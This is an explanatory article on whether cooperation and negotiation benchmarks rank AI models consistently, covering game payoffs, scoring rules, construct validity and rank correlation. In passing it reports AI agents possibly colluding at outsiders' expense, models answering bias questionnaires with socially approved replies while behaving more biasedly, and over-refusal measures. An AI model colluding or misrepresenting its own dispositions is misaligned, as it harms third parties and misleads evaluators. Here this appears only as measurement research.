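# Do cooperation and negotiation benchmarks rank AI models the same way?

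## Tests of cooperation for AI models and the rankings they produce

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly work as agents that buy, book and negotiate for users with little supervision. Sometimes they deal with other agents whose users want something different. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a scenario in which agents from different providers buy services from one another, divide work and share resources, and warns that choices that make sense for each agent alone can together lead to free-riding, exploitation or conflict. To study how models behave in such situations, researchers have mostly used games that economists designed for experiments on people. A set of games with a fixed procedure and a scoring rule makes a benchmark, and many benchmarks rank the models in a table.

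### The games

The best known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models with these payoffs. If the other player cooperates, defecting gives a player 5 points instead of 3, and if the other defects, it gives 1 instead of 0. Each player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. A situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts that way, is called a social dilemma.

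Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own choice. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could defect and rise from 3 points to 5. It is a Pareto optimum, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The lopsided outcome of 5 and 0 is also a Pareto optimum, since any change would leave the defector with fewer points. Total points do distinguish mutual cooperation, which yields 6, from the lopsided outcome, which yields 5, and mutual defection, which yields 2.

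Many tests repeat the game, and the equilibrium then depends on whether the players know which round is last. If both know that round ten is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so both should defect. Cooperating in round nine then can't secure cooperation in round ten, so both should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Without a known last round, the prospect of retaliation can make cooperation an equilibrium. Affonso's prompts state the number of rounds. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the game continues after each round with a probability of 0.8, so it lasts five rounds on average. A model that cooperates throughout therefore departs from equilibrium play in Affonso's test but may well be following it in *CoopEval*.

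The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) give ten players 20 tokens each per round, double the tokens they contribute to a common pot, and divide the result equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 40. A player who contributes nothing while the other nine contribute everything keeps 20 tokens and receives 36 from the pot, ending with 56. Each contributed token returns only a fifth of a token to its contributor, so the equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, which leaves each player with 20.

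A common-pool resource is a stock, such as a fishery or a forest, that several parties harvest and that grows back. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which each player harvests either with restraint or intensively, and intensive harvesting takes twice as much. With four players and a full stock of 16 units, if all four harvest with restraint, each gets 2 units per round and regrowth replaces the whole harvest. If one harvests intensively, that player gets 4 units and the next round starts with a stock of 13.5. If all four harvest intensively at the start, the stock falls to zero and stays there, so each finishes a 20-round game with 4 units instead of 40. Unlike in the public goods game, damage carries over from one round to the next, and a group can do well for a while before the stock collapses.

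In the trust game, a sender passes some money to a receiver, the sum is tripled, and the receiver decides how much to return. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, and a sender who expects that sends nothing, so both miss out on the gain. The game tests the sender's willingness to take a risk on someone and the receiver's willingness to repay it. Tewolde and colleagues reduce the game to a single simultaneous choice. If the sender invests, both players get 10 points when the receiver shares, but the sender gets 0 and the receiver 20 when the receiver keeps everything.

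The ultimatum game is not strictly a social dilemma, though suites often include it as a measure of fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Affonso cites an average human offer of 40 per cent across 37 studies, although a responder interested only in money would accept any amount above zero. In the related Nash demand game, both players claim a share at the same time, called the demand ratio, and receive it only if the two claims fit within the total.

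Real negotiations usually cover several issues, so the joint surplus, the total value a deal creates for all parties, depends on the terms. Suppose a buyer and a seller have to settle a delivery date and a payment date. Early delivery is worth 8 points to the buyer and late payment 2, while early payment is worth 8 to the seller and late delivery 2. If they meet halfway on both dates, each gets 5 points, for a joint surplus of 10. If they trade early delivery for early payment, each gets 8, for a joint surplus of 16. If the buyer wins on both dates, the buyer gets 10 points, the most possible, but the seller gets none and the joint surplus is again 10.

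### How a language model plays

Experimenters present the game to a language model as text. Affonso's prompt contains the rules in plain words, the history of all earlier rounds, and a question asking for the next choice. The options carry neutral letters such as J and F, drawn at random for each game, because the words "cooperate" and "defect" might sway the answer. A program reads the letter from the reply, calculates the points and adds the round to the history in the next prompt. Replies vary from run to run, so experimenters repeat the game and average the results. Huang and colleagues run each game five times. Affonso ran five trials for each pairing of sixteen mostly cheaper models, but only one trial per game and opponent for nine more advanced ones, and lists this as a limitation.

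Prompts also differ in the goals they give the model. Tewolde and colleagues instruct each model to maximise its own points. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tells the models only that their counterparts run the same model. Willis and colleagues ask the model for either a selfish or a collective strategy, written first in words and then as computer code. The code then plays the game, which makes groups of up to 256 players practical. A model told to maximise its own points may defect because it is following instructions, so a low cooperation rate is hard to interpret as a trait of the model without knowing the prompt.

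Tests also differ in how they handle a reply with no readable choice. The program behind *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the first stand-alone A or B in the text and, if it finds neither, records B along with an error. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), the program asks once more and, if it still finds no choice, leaves the round out of the statistics. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), it plays a random legal move. These rules can change a model's place in a ranking. In a two-option game, a model that never gave a readable answer would score 0 per cent cooperation if the default is to defect and about 50 per cent with random moves, and it would get no score if the program drops the rounds.

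Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found this problem in their own earlier data. They had capped replies at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), and Kimi K2, a model that reasons at length before it answers, often used up the allowance and returned nothing. The software recorded defection in 78 per cent of its prisoner's dilemma entries. The error also lowered the ratings of Kimi K2's opponents on that game by 116 to 144 points, because Kimi K2 seemed to defect against them.

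The choice of opponent matters just as much. In self-play a model plays copies of itself, in cross-play it plays other models, and in fixed-strategy play it plays a program. The usual example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. In a ten-round game, a model that behaves like tit-for-tat will cooperate in every round against its own copy, but only in the first round against a program that always defects. Affonso's sixteen cheaper models played one another as well as programs, while the nine advanced ones played only programs, so part of any gap between the two groups may come from the difference in opponents.

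### What the scores count

Some scores measure a model's own behavior, such as its cooperation rate (the share of its choices that are the cooperative option) or its average contribution in a public goods game. Others measure the group's outcome, such as how long a shared stock survives, how much joint surplus a negotiation creates, or, for Willis and colleagues, the group's total earnings on a scale from 0 (the worst total the game allows) to 1 (the best). Total earnings match cooperation only loosely, because in their common-pool game the group earns the most when everyone holds back for 19 rounds and harvests heavily in the last, when there is no future harvest to protect.

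Other tests score models by how well they do for themselves. Tewolde and colleagues argue that a player's performance in games of this kind can only be measured relative to the other players. Their main score is a model's average points, rescaled so that 0 is what it would earn if everyone defected and 1 is what it would earn if everyone cooperated. A model that cooperates while others defect can score below 0, as GPT-4o did. It was the only one of their six models that still cooperated about half the time in most of the plain one-shot games. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that included a three-player prisoner's dilemma with a round of chat before each choice. The organisers ranked the entrants by a skill rating computed from match results, which rewards doing better than the other players.

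Some tests score models by how closely they follow the Nash equilibrium, so cooperative models can score lower. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) recounts that early studies often treated models as approximations of the perfectly rational economic actor and checked whether they reached this equilibrium. Huang and colleagues take this approach in their public goods game, where they define contributing nothing as the optimal strategy and give a model a higher score the less it contributes. They observe that GPT-3.5 cooperated spontaneously, which raised the group's welfare but lowered the model's score. Their overall score does not simply reverse a cooperation ranking, however, because it averages in other games whose equilibrium coincides with the common good. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* also uses the equilibrium as its reference point, but a model does well there by exceeding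 the equilibrium payoff jointly with its copies. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares models with people. Human players cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time in one condition, so a model that cooperates in more than 80 per cent of rounds counts as a poor match.

A small calculation with the payoffs from the start of this section shows roughly how far these scores can differ. It uses three hypothetical models, one that always cooperates, one that plays tit-for-tat and one that always defects. Each plays ten rounds against a copy of itself and ten against each of the other two.

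| Model | Cooperation rate | Joint points of two copies | Own points in all three games | Choices that match the one-round equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100% | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 70% | 60 | 69 | 30% |
| Always defects | 0% | 20 | 74 | 100% |

Ranking the models by their own points or by closeness to equilibrium reverses the order by cooperation rate, and ranking them by the points two copies of a model earn together ties the top two. The order by own points also depends on which players are in the field. Adding a second tit-for-tat player changes the totals to 99 for tit-for-tat, 90 for the constant cooperator and 88 for the constant defector, although no model has changed its behaviour.

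Benchmarks can appear to disagree only because their scores run in opposite directions, so anyone comparing them has to align the scores first. Researchers then use rank correlations to check whether a model that ranks high on one test of cooperation also ranks high on the others, or whether each game produces its own order.

Whether cooperation and negotiation benchmarks rank models the same way matters to anyone who has to choose a model from a single score, which may be all that is available. Among the hundreds of benchmarks on the popular leaderboards in April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found only two that concern several agents interacting. Affonso argues that certifying agents for economic work by their general capabilities would miss whether they cooperate, and proposes testing them with games. But a high cooperation rate is not always desirable, because agents that cooperate smoothly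 can also collude at the expense of outsiders, as Tewolde points out. Certification by games also assumes that behaviour carries over to other situations. A marketplace that admitted agents by their cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma would be relying on the same agents to limit their use of a shared server and repay a partner who trusted them first.

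## What a general cooperative disposition predicts, and how rank agreement is measured

Admitting agents by their cooperation rate in a single game assumes there is a cooperative disposition, a stable tendency to cooperate across different situations. Experimenters can't observe this tendency directly, so they infer it from choices in particular games. Psychologists face the same problem with traits such as anxiety, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain what would justify the inference. They call such an attribute a construct. A construct comes with predictions about how people who have it will probably act in given situations, and researchers have more reason to trust a test of it when those predictions hold.

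Their example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from -1 to +1, and 0 means no relationship.) That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence. The claim would be better supported if the scores also correlated with friends' ratings of how tense the student is, with how badly electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and with an established anxiety scale. The scores should not correlate with social class or career plans, since that would suggest that the test measures academic ambition. Similarly, a model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma describes its behaviour in that game, and the broader claim that the model is cooperative needs evidence from fisheries, trust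 games and negotiations.

Some psychologists rejected inferring an attribute from behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl quote one of them, Anastasi, who considered it pure speculation to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion. They reply that people who use tests have to predict behaviour in situations for which nobody has measured a correlation. Someone who sends an agent to negotiate is in the same position, because no benchmark contains the exact deals the agent will meet.

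### Four accounts of cooperation scores

Suppose researchers give the same models several tests of cooperation. The correlations they should expect depend on what produces the scores.

The single-trait account holds that each model has one general level of cooperativeness that shows in every game. If so, models should keep roughly the same order from test to test, and every pair of tests should correlate positively after researchers correct for noise. These correlations can differ in size. If two tests have only the trait in common, the correlation between them is the product of each test's correlation with the trait, so tests that correlate 0.9 and 0.6 with the trait would correlate 0.54 with each other.

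On the separate-traits account, models differ in several tendencies that vary independently: reciprocity (repaying what another player did), restraint (taking less than one could from a shared stock), coordination (settling on choices that fit with other players' choices), and generosity (giving up points for someone else's benefit). The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the receiver's role in the trust game both involve repaying a partner, so they should rank models alike. Their rankings need not match those from a fishery game, which calls for restraint. The correlations between games would then form clusters, and a buyer would need one score per cluster.

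On the situation account, models have only habits tied to a particular wording, opponent or set of rules. The order of the models would then change when an experimenter rewords the game, even if the payoffs stay the same. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found such a reversal in a bluffing game, where each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least as high, and may challenge the other's claim. Under the original wording, Claude Haiku's bluff rate was near 0.59 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.08. When the prompt was reframed, Claude Haiku's rate stayed the same and GPT-4o-mini's rose to between 0.65 and 0.67, which reversed their order. Within a given wording, the models had stable habits. A bluff rate fitted to each model predicted choices not used in the fitting at least as well as any equilibrium theory the researchers tried. Bluffing isn't cooperation, and two models can't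 show how common such reversals are, but the example shows why stable behaviour on one test is weak evidence for a general trait.

The proxy account accepts that cooperation tests may correlate and attributes the correlation to something else. General ability is the obvious candidate, since a more able model may keep the rules straight and see that cooperation pays in a long game. An answering habit, such as choosing whichever option sounds agreeable, could have the same effect. Researchers can check by holding the suspected cause constant. If *x* and *y* are two cooperation tests and *z* is a test of ability, the partial correlation between *x* and *y* is

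(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

If two cooperation tests each correlate 0.7 with ability and 0.49 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for ability is zero, and ability accounts for all the agreement between them. If they correlate only 0.3 with each other, the partial correlation is about -0.37, so among equally able models, those that look more cooperative on one test would tend to look less cooperative on the other.

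Differences in ability can also hide agreement between benchmarks. Cronbach and Meehl note that two tests of the same construct may correlate weakly if a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. This could happen with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. More able models might cooperate less than others in the version Affonso used, where the players know which round is last, and more than others in *CoopEval*, where they don't. Holding ability constant would then raise the correlation between the two.

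| Account | Correlations between different tests | Order of models after a change of wording or opponent | Correlations with ability and answering habits held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trait | All positive | Mostly stays | Stay positive |
| Separate traits | High within clusters, low between them | Mostly stays | Clusters remain |
| Situation-bound habits | Low, unless tests share wording and opponents | Changes | Stay low |
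| Proxy for ability or an answering habit | Positive | Stays if ability is the cause, may change if a habit is | Vanish or turn negative |

The accounts can all be true at once. Models might have a weak general trait and a few stronger specific ones, and also be quite sensitive to wording.

### How Spearman's correlation works

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how far two tests put the same models in the same order. If *n* is the number of models, *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, and no models tie, then

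ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If one test ranks six models from 1 to 6 and a second test swaps 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, each model moves by one place, so each d² is 1 and they sum to 6. The formula gives 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. Only 21 of the 720 possible orders of six models match the original order at least this closely, so a random order would do so about 3 per cent of the time.

Because the formula squares the differences, large rank differences count for much more than small ones. If the top and bottom models swap ranks and the other four keep theirs, the squared differences sum to 50 and ρ falls to -0.43. This weighting doesn't always match what a buyer cares about. In the example with ρ = 0.83, the two tests rank different models first.

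Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between models. Two tests can have a ρ of 1 even if cooperation rates run from 5 to 15 per cent on one and from 80 to 95 per cent on the other. When all models score near the minimum (a floor effect) or near the maximum, small chance differences decide their order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a comparison of 56 benchmarks, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) dropped four on which the best model barely led the median one. Pechon-Elkins and Chun dropped a word-matching game from their ratings because both players always received the same score, so the game could not rank anyone. When only some models tie, analysts usually give each the average of the ranks they share and compute an ordinary correlation on the ranks.

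### What noise does to a correlation

Reliability is how far a test gives the same result when researchers repeat it on the same models. On a scale from 0 to 1, a test with reliability 1 reproduces its scores exactly and a test with reliability 0 yields only noise. Noise in either test pulls the correlation between them towards zero. Spearman worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

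If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.42, or about 0.52. With those reliabilities, even two tests of exactly the same trait would correlate at only about 0.65. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, applied this reasoning to human ratings of model behaviour, which had reliabilities from 0.31 to 0.62. No other measure could therefore be expected to correlate with the ratings above 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait.

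Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates the true correlation, but the estimate is only as good as the reliabilities used. An observed correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.46 with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, and 0.87 with reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. A researcher who guesses the reliabilities too low can make almost any weak positive correlation look like support for a general trait. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations but approximate for ranks.

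A more serious condition is that the errors in the two tests must be unrelated. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that empty replies had been recorded as fixed moves in all four of their games. A shared fault like this can create a correlation between games that have nothing else in common, and no correction for reliability will remove it. Their first release reported a correlation across games, but after they discarded the invalid replies, too little data remained to estimate one.

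Repeating a test under slightly different conditions is a harder check than rerunning it unchanged. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. On ten shared benchmarks the mean ρ was 0.74. On four others, where models had to write out an answer that exactly matched a label, it was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and Desai and colleagues' prompts did not. These averages are rough because the two studies shared only three models, which limits ρ to four possible values (-1, -0.5, 0.5 and 1). Still, this small difference in prompting may have been enough to change the rankings.

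### How many models, and how independent

Most comparisons of cooperation tests cover at most a few dozen models. A study of 25 models that finds ρ = 0.4 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.7. The usual way to calculate it converts the correlation to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which is 0.42 here, with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.21. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives 0.01 to 0.69. That range runs from almost no correlation to about the correlation expected if two tests with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 measured the same trait, so the result doesn't show which account is right. Even with 100 models, the interval would be about 0.22 to 0.55.

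The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, which they usually aren't. Models from the same developer tend to share training data, training methods and written guidelines for behaviour. If 25 models came from five developers, and each developer's five models behaved identically, the study would effectively have five data points, and the interval around 0.4 would run from about -0.75 to 0.95. In practice a developer's models do differ, so the true uncertainty lies between that of five independent models and that of 25. One developer whose models score high on everything can also produce a sizeable correlation by itself.

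Affonso found that cooperation diverged between providers and between generations of models. *Not a Monolith* (2026), which has each model write a complete strategy instead of choosing move by move, reports that leading Chinese models also diverge by laboratory. If the developer explains much of the variation in cooperation, a fifth model from the same company adds little information about whether two tests agree.

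Researchers have ways to allow for this. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models from 31 families and calculated their intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole families at random, with replacement, and recomputes the correlation each time. If the result depends on one family, the correlation varies widely between draws. Contreras tested 25 models from 17 developers, then removed each developer in turn and checked whether the conclusions changed. Both methods help avoid treating a large family as a large sample, though neither supplies the missing data.

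### Rankings that differ without any error

Two tests can rank models differently even if neither has any noise. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates 100 per cent of the time with a constant cooperator and 10 per cent of the time with a constant defector. Compare a model that plays this way with three hypothetical models that cooperate at a fixed rate whatever the opponent does:

| Model | Cooperation rate with a constant cooperator | Cooperation rate with a constant defector |
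|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 10% |
| Cooperates in 8 rounds of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Cooperates in 5 rounds of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Cooperates in 2 rounds of 10 | 20% | 20% |

Tit-for-tat ranks first in one test and last in the other, and ρ between the two tests is -0.2. Among the other three models, ρ is 1. Every model here is perfectly consistent, so rerunning the tests would give the same numbers.

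A low rank correlation is therefore evidence against an unconditional tendency to cooperate, but it doesn't rule out a stable disposition that depends on what the partner does. Reciprocity is a construct in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, and it predicts the pair of rates in the first row. Averaging the two rates would give tit-for-tat 55 per cent, almost the same as a model that cooperates in half its rounds whatever its partner does, although the two would treat their partners very differently. The gap between the rates measures reciprocity better, and is 90 points for tit-for-tat and zero for the others. Researchers can then test whether models with a large gap in the prisoner's dilemma also have one in the trust game.

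### Convergent and discriminant validity

Correlating two cooperation tests with each other is only part of the check. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that tests lack convergent validity if they disagree with other tests of the same trait, and lack discriminant validity if they agree too closely with tests of a different trait. They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. For example, a peer's rating of someone's honesty reflects both the person's honesty and the habits of people who fill in ratings, such as giving high marks for everything to those they like.

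To separate the two influences, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods each and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Applied to models, the traits might be reciprocity and restraint. One method could present the games as payoff rules with lettered options, and the other as an exchange of emails. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements, which in this case would read as follows:

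- Reciprocity in the payoff format correlates substantially with reciprocity in the email format.
- That correlation is higher than the one between reciprocity in one format and restraint in the other.
- It is also higher than the correlation between reciprocity and restraint in the same format.
- The traits relate to one another in the same way whichever format the researcher uses.

In the paper's invented example, measurements of the same trait by two methods correlate at 0.57. Measurements of two different traits correlate at 0.51 when the same method measures both and 0.22 when different methods do. The shared method accounts for the difference. A researcher who had only the 0.51 correlation could easily mistake it for a real link between the traits.

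Campbell and Fiske show how this happens with a study of attitudes towards authority. In interviews, people's attitudes towards their father and their boss correlated at 0.64, which looks like a general attitude towards authority. The same people also described both figures on a checklist of traits. Attitude towards the boss in the interview correlated at -0.10 with attitude towards the boss on the checklist, and the correlations between father and boss across the two methods were 0.08 and 0.19. The apparent general attitude had come almost entirely from the interview method. A correlation between two social dilemmas is open to the same doubt when both use the same prompt template, lettered options and instruction about points.

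Their classic example of failed discrimination is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Its subtests on remembering faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states correlated with one another at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, and about as well or better with subtests of mental alertness, such as vocabulary. The scores did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability. A cooperation benchmark would have the same problem if its ranking were closer to a reasoning leaderboard's than to those of other cooperation benchmarks.

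The paper also places reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts using methods as different as possible. Running a prompt twice is near the reliability end, rewording it is closer to validity, and comparing a matrix game with a negotiation is closer still. High agreement between similar methods is weak evidence that very different methods will agree.

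When two methods disagree, their correlation alone doesn't show why. Cronbach and Meehl say that either test could be at fault, or the construct itself. Campbell and Fiske list similar possibilities, including that the supposed trait is not a single trait and that people's responses depend on the particular features of each test. For cooperation, that last possibility is the situation account. Campbell and Fiske advise checking what else each test correlates with, since a test that fails to measure one trait may measure another.

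Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even in psychology, few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

### Validity checks on language-model benchmarks

Desai and colleagues applied these ideas to language models. They labelled 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks with the concept each was designed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. After exclusions, they computed ρ for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models similarly, but rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched those on other reasoning tests. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly, and for refusal and bias many correlations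 were near zero or negative.

Some safety benchmarks fit the proxy account. For example, a model taking BBQ, a common test of social bias, might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then be asked who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). Cooperation scores have a similar weakness, because a model that misreads the payoffs may choose the cooperative option by mistake.

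The comparison also sorted benchmarks by format: multiple choice, written answers checked for an exact match, and written answers graded by another language model. A shared format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When format was defined only by whether a language model did the grading, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to about zero. Cooperation benchmarks vary at least as much in format, from lettered choices to strategies in code and negotiation by message.

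One pair of concepts was clearly distinct. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of over-refusal, which count how often a model turns down harmless requests. Ranking models by the refusal benchmark alone would put a model that refuses everything at the top. Similarly, a cooperation test whose partners all cooperate can't distinguish a model that reciprocates from one that anyone can exploit.

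The results don't transfer directly to games. Desai and colleagues left out tasks that take more than one turn, which excludes repeated dilemmas and negotiations. They also didn't control for general ability, which may drive scores on many benchmarks. They warn that weak correlations between safety benchmarks may mean that safety has many aspects, rather than that the tests are bad. That caution fits cooperation well, given the four tendencies in the separate-traits account.

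General ability is hard to remove because it is closely linked to model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many scores. Affonso applied the same method to a battery of 38 games. In Kearns's data, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Kearns points out that human populations have no equivalent, so researchers using methods that psychologists built for people may mistake a design choice for a trait. A statistical model that included size fitted the data better and removed the dominant factor. Size may not have the same influence on cooperation, but a study of cooperation that covers both small and large models needs to check.

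*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes building a full multitrait-multimethod matrix for language models by testing the same trait with direct questions, paraphrases and different languages. In its example, a model handles a Bengali idiom well when the question is in English but badly when it is in Bengali, so the apparent skill depends on the language of the question. The equivalent for a cooperation test would be to present one dilemma, with the same payoffs, in several wordings and languages before comparing it with any other game.

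### Tests that agree with each other but not with behaviour

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found that related tests can correlate as theory predicts and still fail to forecast what models do. They gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists had validated on people, covering sexism, racism and moral values. They asked each question separately and repeated everything with five random seeds. Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another as they do in people. Sexism scores correlated 0.47 with racism scores, benevolent sexism (the view of women as pure and in need of protection) correlated 0.43 with respect for authority, and hostile sexism correlated -0.37 with concern for fairness.

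The models then did ordinary tasks. For sexism, each model wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women, and a program counted the stereotyped words. For racism, each model recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in race, and bias was measured by comparing the prosperity of the recommended areas. For morality, each model gave advice on everyday dilemmas. On every trait, the correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were either weakly positive or negative. Some of the correlations for sexism and racism were clearly negative, and in those cases the models with the most biased behaviour tended to get the best questionnaire scores.

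Both halves of this result rest on few models. With 17 models, a correlation of 0.47 has a confidence interval from about 0 to 0.78, so the agreement between questionnaires is uncertain. The downstream comparison covers 16 models from four developers. Noise may have obscured a relationship for sexism, where the models' letter scores lie close together. It is a poor explanation for the racism result, because the models' average scores ranged from 0.01 to 3.21 and no model's five runs had a standard deviation above 0.31. Noise also pulls correlations towards zero, so noise alone doesn't turn a positive relationship into a strongly negative one.

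A shared method would explain the pattern better, though neither explanation is proven. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions on sensitive topics may trigger a model's trained caution, while a request for a reference letter does not. A model that gives the socially approved answer everywhere would score low on sexism and racism and high on fairness. If models do this to different degrees, their scores would show the correlations that theory predicts. Jung and colleagues also found that larger models within a family tended to make more biased housing recommendations while scoring lower on the racism questionnaire, which fits the idea that larger models learn the approved answers more thoroughly in training.

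When the authors reworded the questions, most models changed their answers no more often than a comparison group of 144 people did. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the answers much more. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19 per cent of the time. The equivalent check for a game with lettered options is to swap which letter means cooperation.

Contreras tested whether the failure came from using questionnaires written for people. The new questionnaire had 300 items on behaviours typical of language models, such as adding needless disclaimers or refusing too much, and 25 models answered each item 30 times. It was highly consistent by the usual internal measures, but its five scores correlated on average only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The people's ratings agreed much better, at 0.51, with those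 of a panel of language models that rated the same replies, so the 25 models did differ in ways that observers could see. People rated guardedness most reliably, but the models' descriptions of their own guardedness correlated -0.14 with those ratings.

A test can look valid because of the measure chosen to check it. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The two sets of ratings correlated 0.59 with each other. Contreras used these three correlations to test whether a single trait could explain all three sets of scores. If it could, the self-descriptions should correlate at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.3, with the human ratings. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the difference could be due to chance. The same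 calculation works for any three cooperation tests, but it needs many more models to be decisive.

Games have an advantage over questionnaires because the model has to act instead of describing itself. Behaviour in games can still differ from the behaviour that matters, and Affonso says it is untested whether the patterns in the games carry over to negotiation in natural language. Contreras's data suggest that the form of a question can matter even within a single instrument. Some items asked a model to rate statements about itself, and others gave it a short scenario and four possible actions. Both kinds targeted the same tendencies, but their rankings of the 25 models were unrelated, with an average correlation of -0.07.

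## Whether people who cooperate in one game cooperate in others

Economists and psychologists have had the same people play several of these games, usually for real money, to see whether those who cooperate in one also cooperate in others. The correlations between games in these human studies help in judging whether the correlations for AI models are high or low.

### The cooperative phenotype

The best-known claim for a general disposition in people comes from Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), who called it the cooperative phenotype. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) describe the study in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* The 576 participants played one round each of a public goods game, both roles of the trust game, and the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. They also played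 several games about punishing others. In a factor analysis, the cooperation decisions fell on one factor and the punishment decisions on another. The researchers concluded that people have a general and lasting inclination to benefit others at their own expense. They didn't claim that the games were interchangeable, since expectations about other players influence decisions in some games and not others. Average cooperation in the games correlated with endorsing cooperative values, but not with people's reports of how cooperative they had been in the past.

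*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) tested whether people who cooperate in one game cooperate in others, using more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. The Norwegians came from a nationally representative panel. The sums were large (2,000 kroner to divide in the dictator game), but the researchers drew only a few participants for payment, so most people's choices cost them nothing. Most correlations between cooperation games were positive and small. The correlation between giving in the dictator game and contributing in the public goods game was 0.31 in the American sample, close to the figure in the original American study, but 0.22 in Norway, 0.13 in Austria and 0.12 in Sweden.

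Behaviour was steadier over time. About four months after the first games, the Norwegians played a prisoner's dilemma and another dictator game. The cooperation rate was about 30 per cent among those who had earlier kept everything in both games, about 50 per cent among those who had given part of their money, and about 60 per cent among those who had given everything. The more generous groups still cooperated more, but the gaps were small enough that many individuals must have changed their behaviour.

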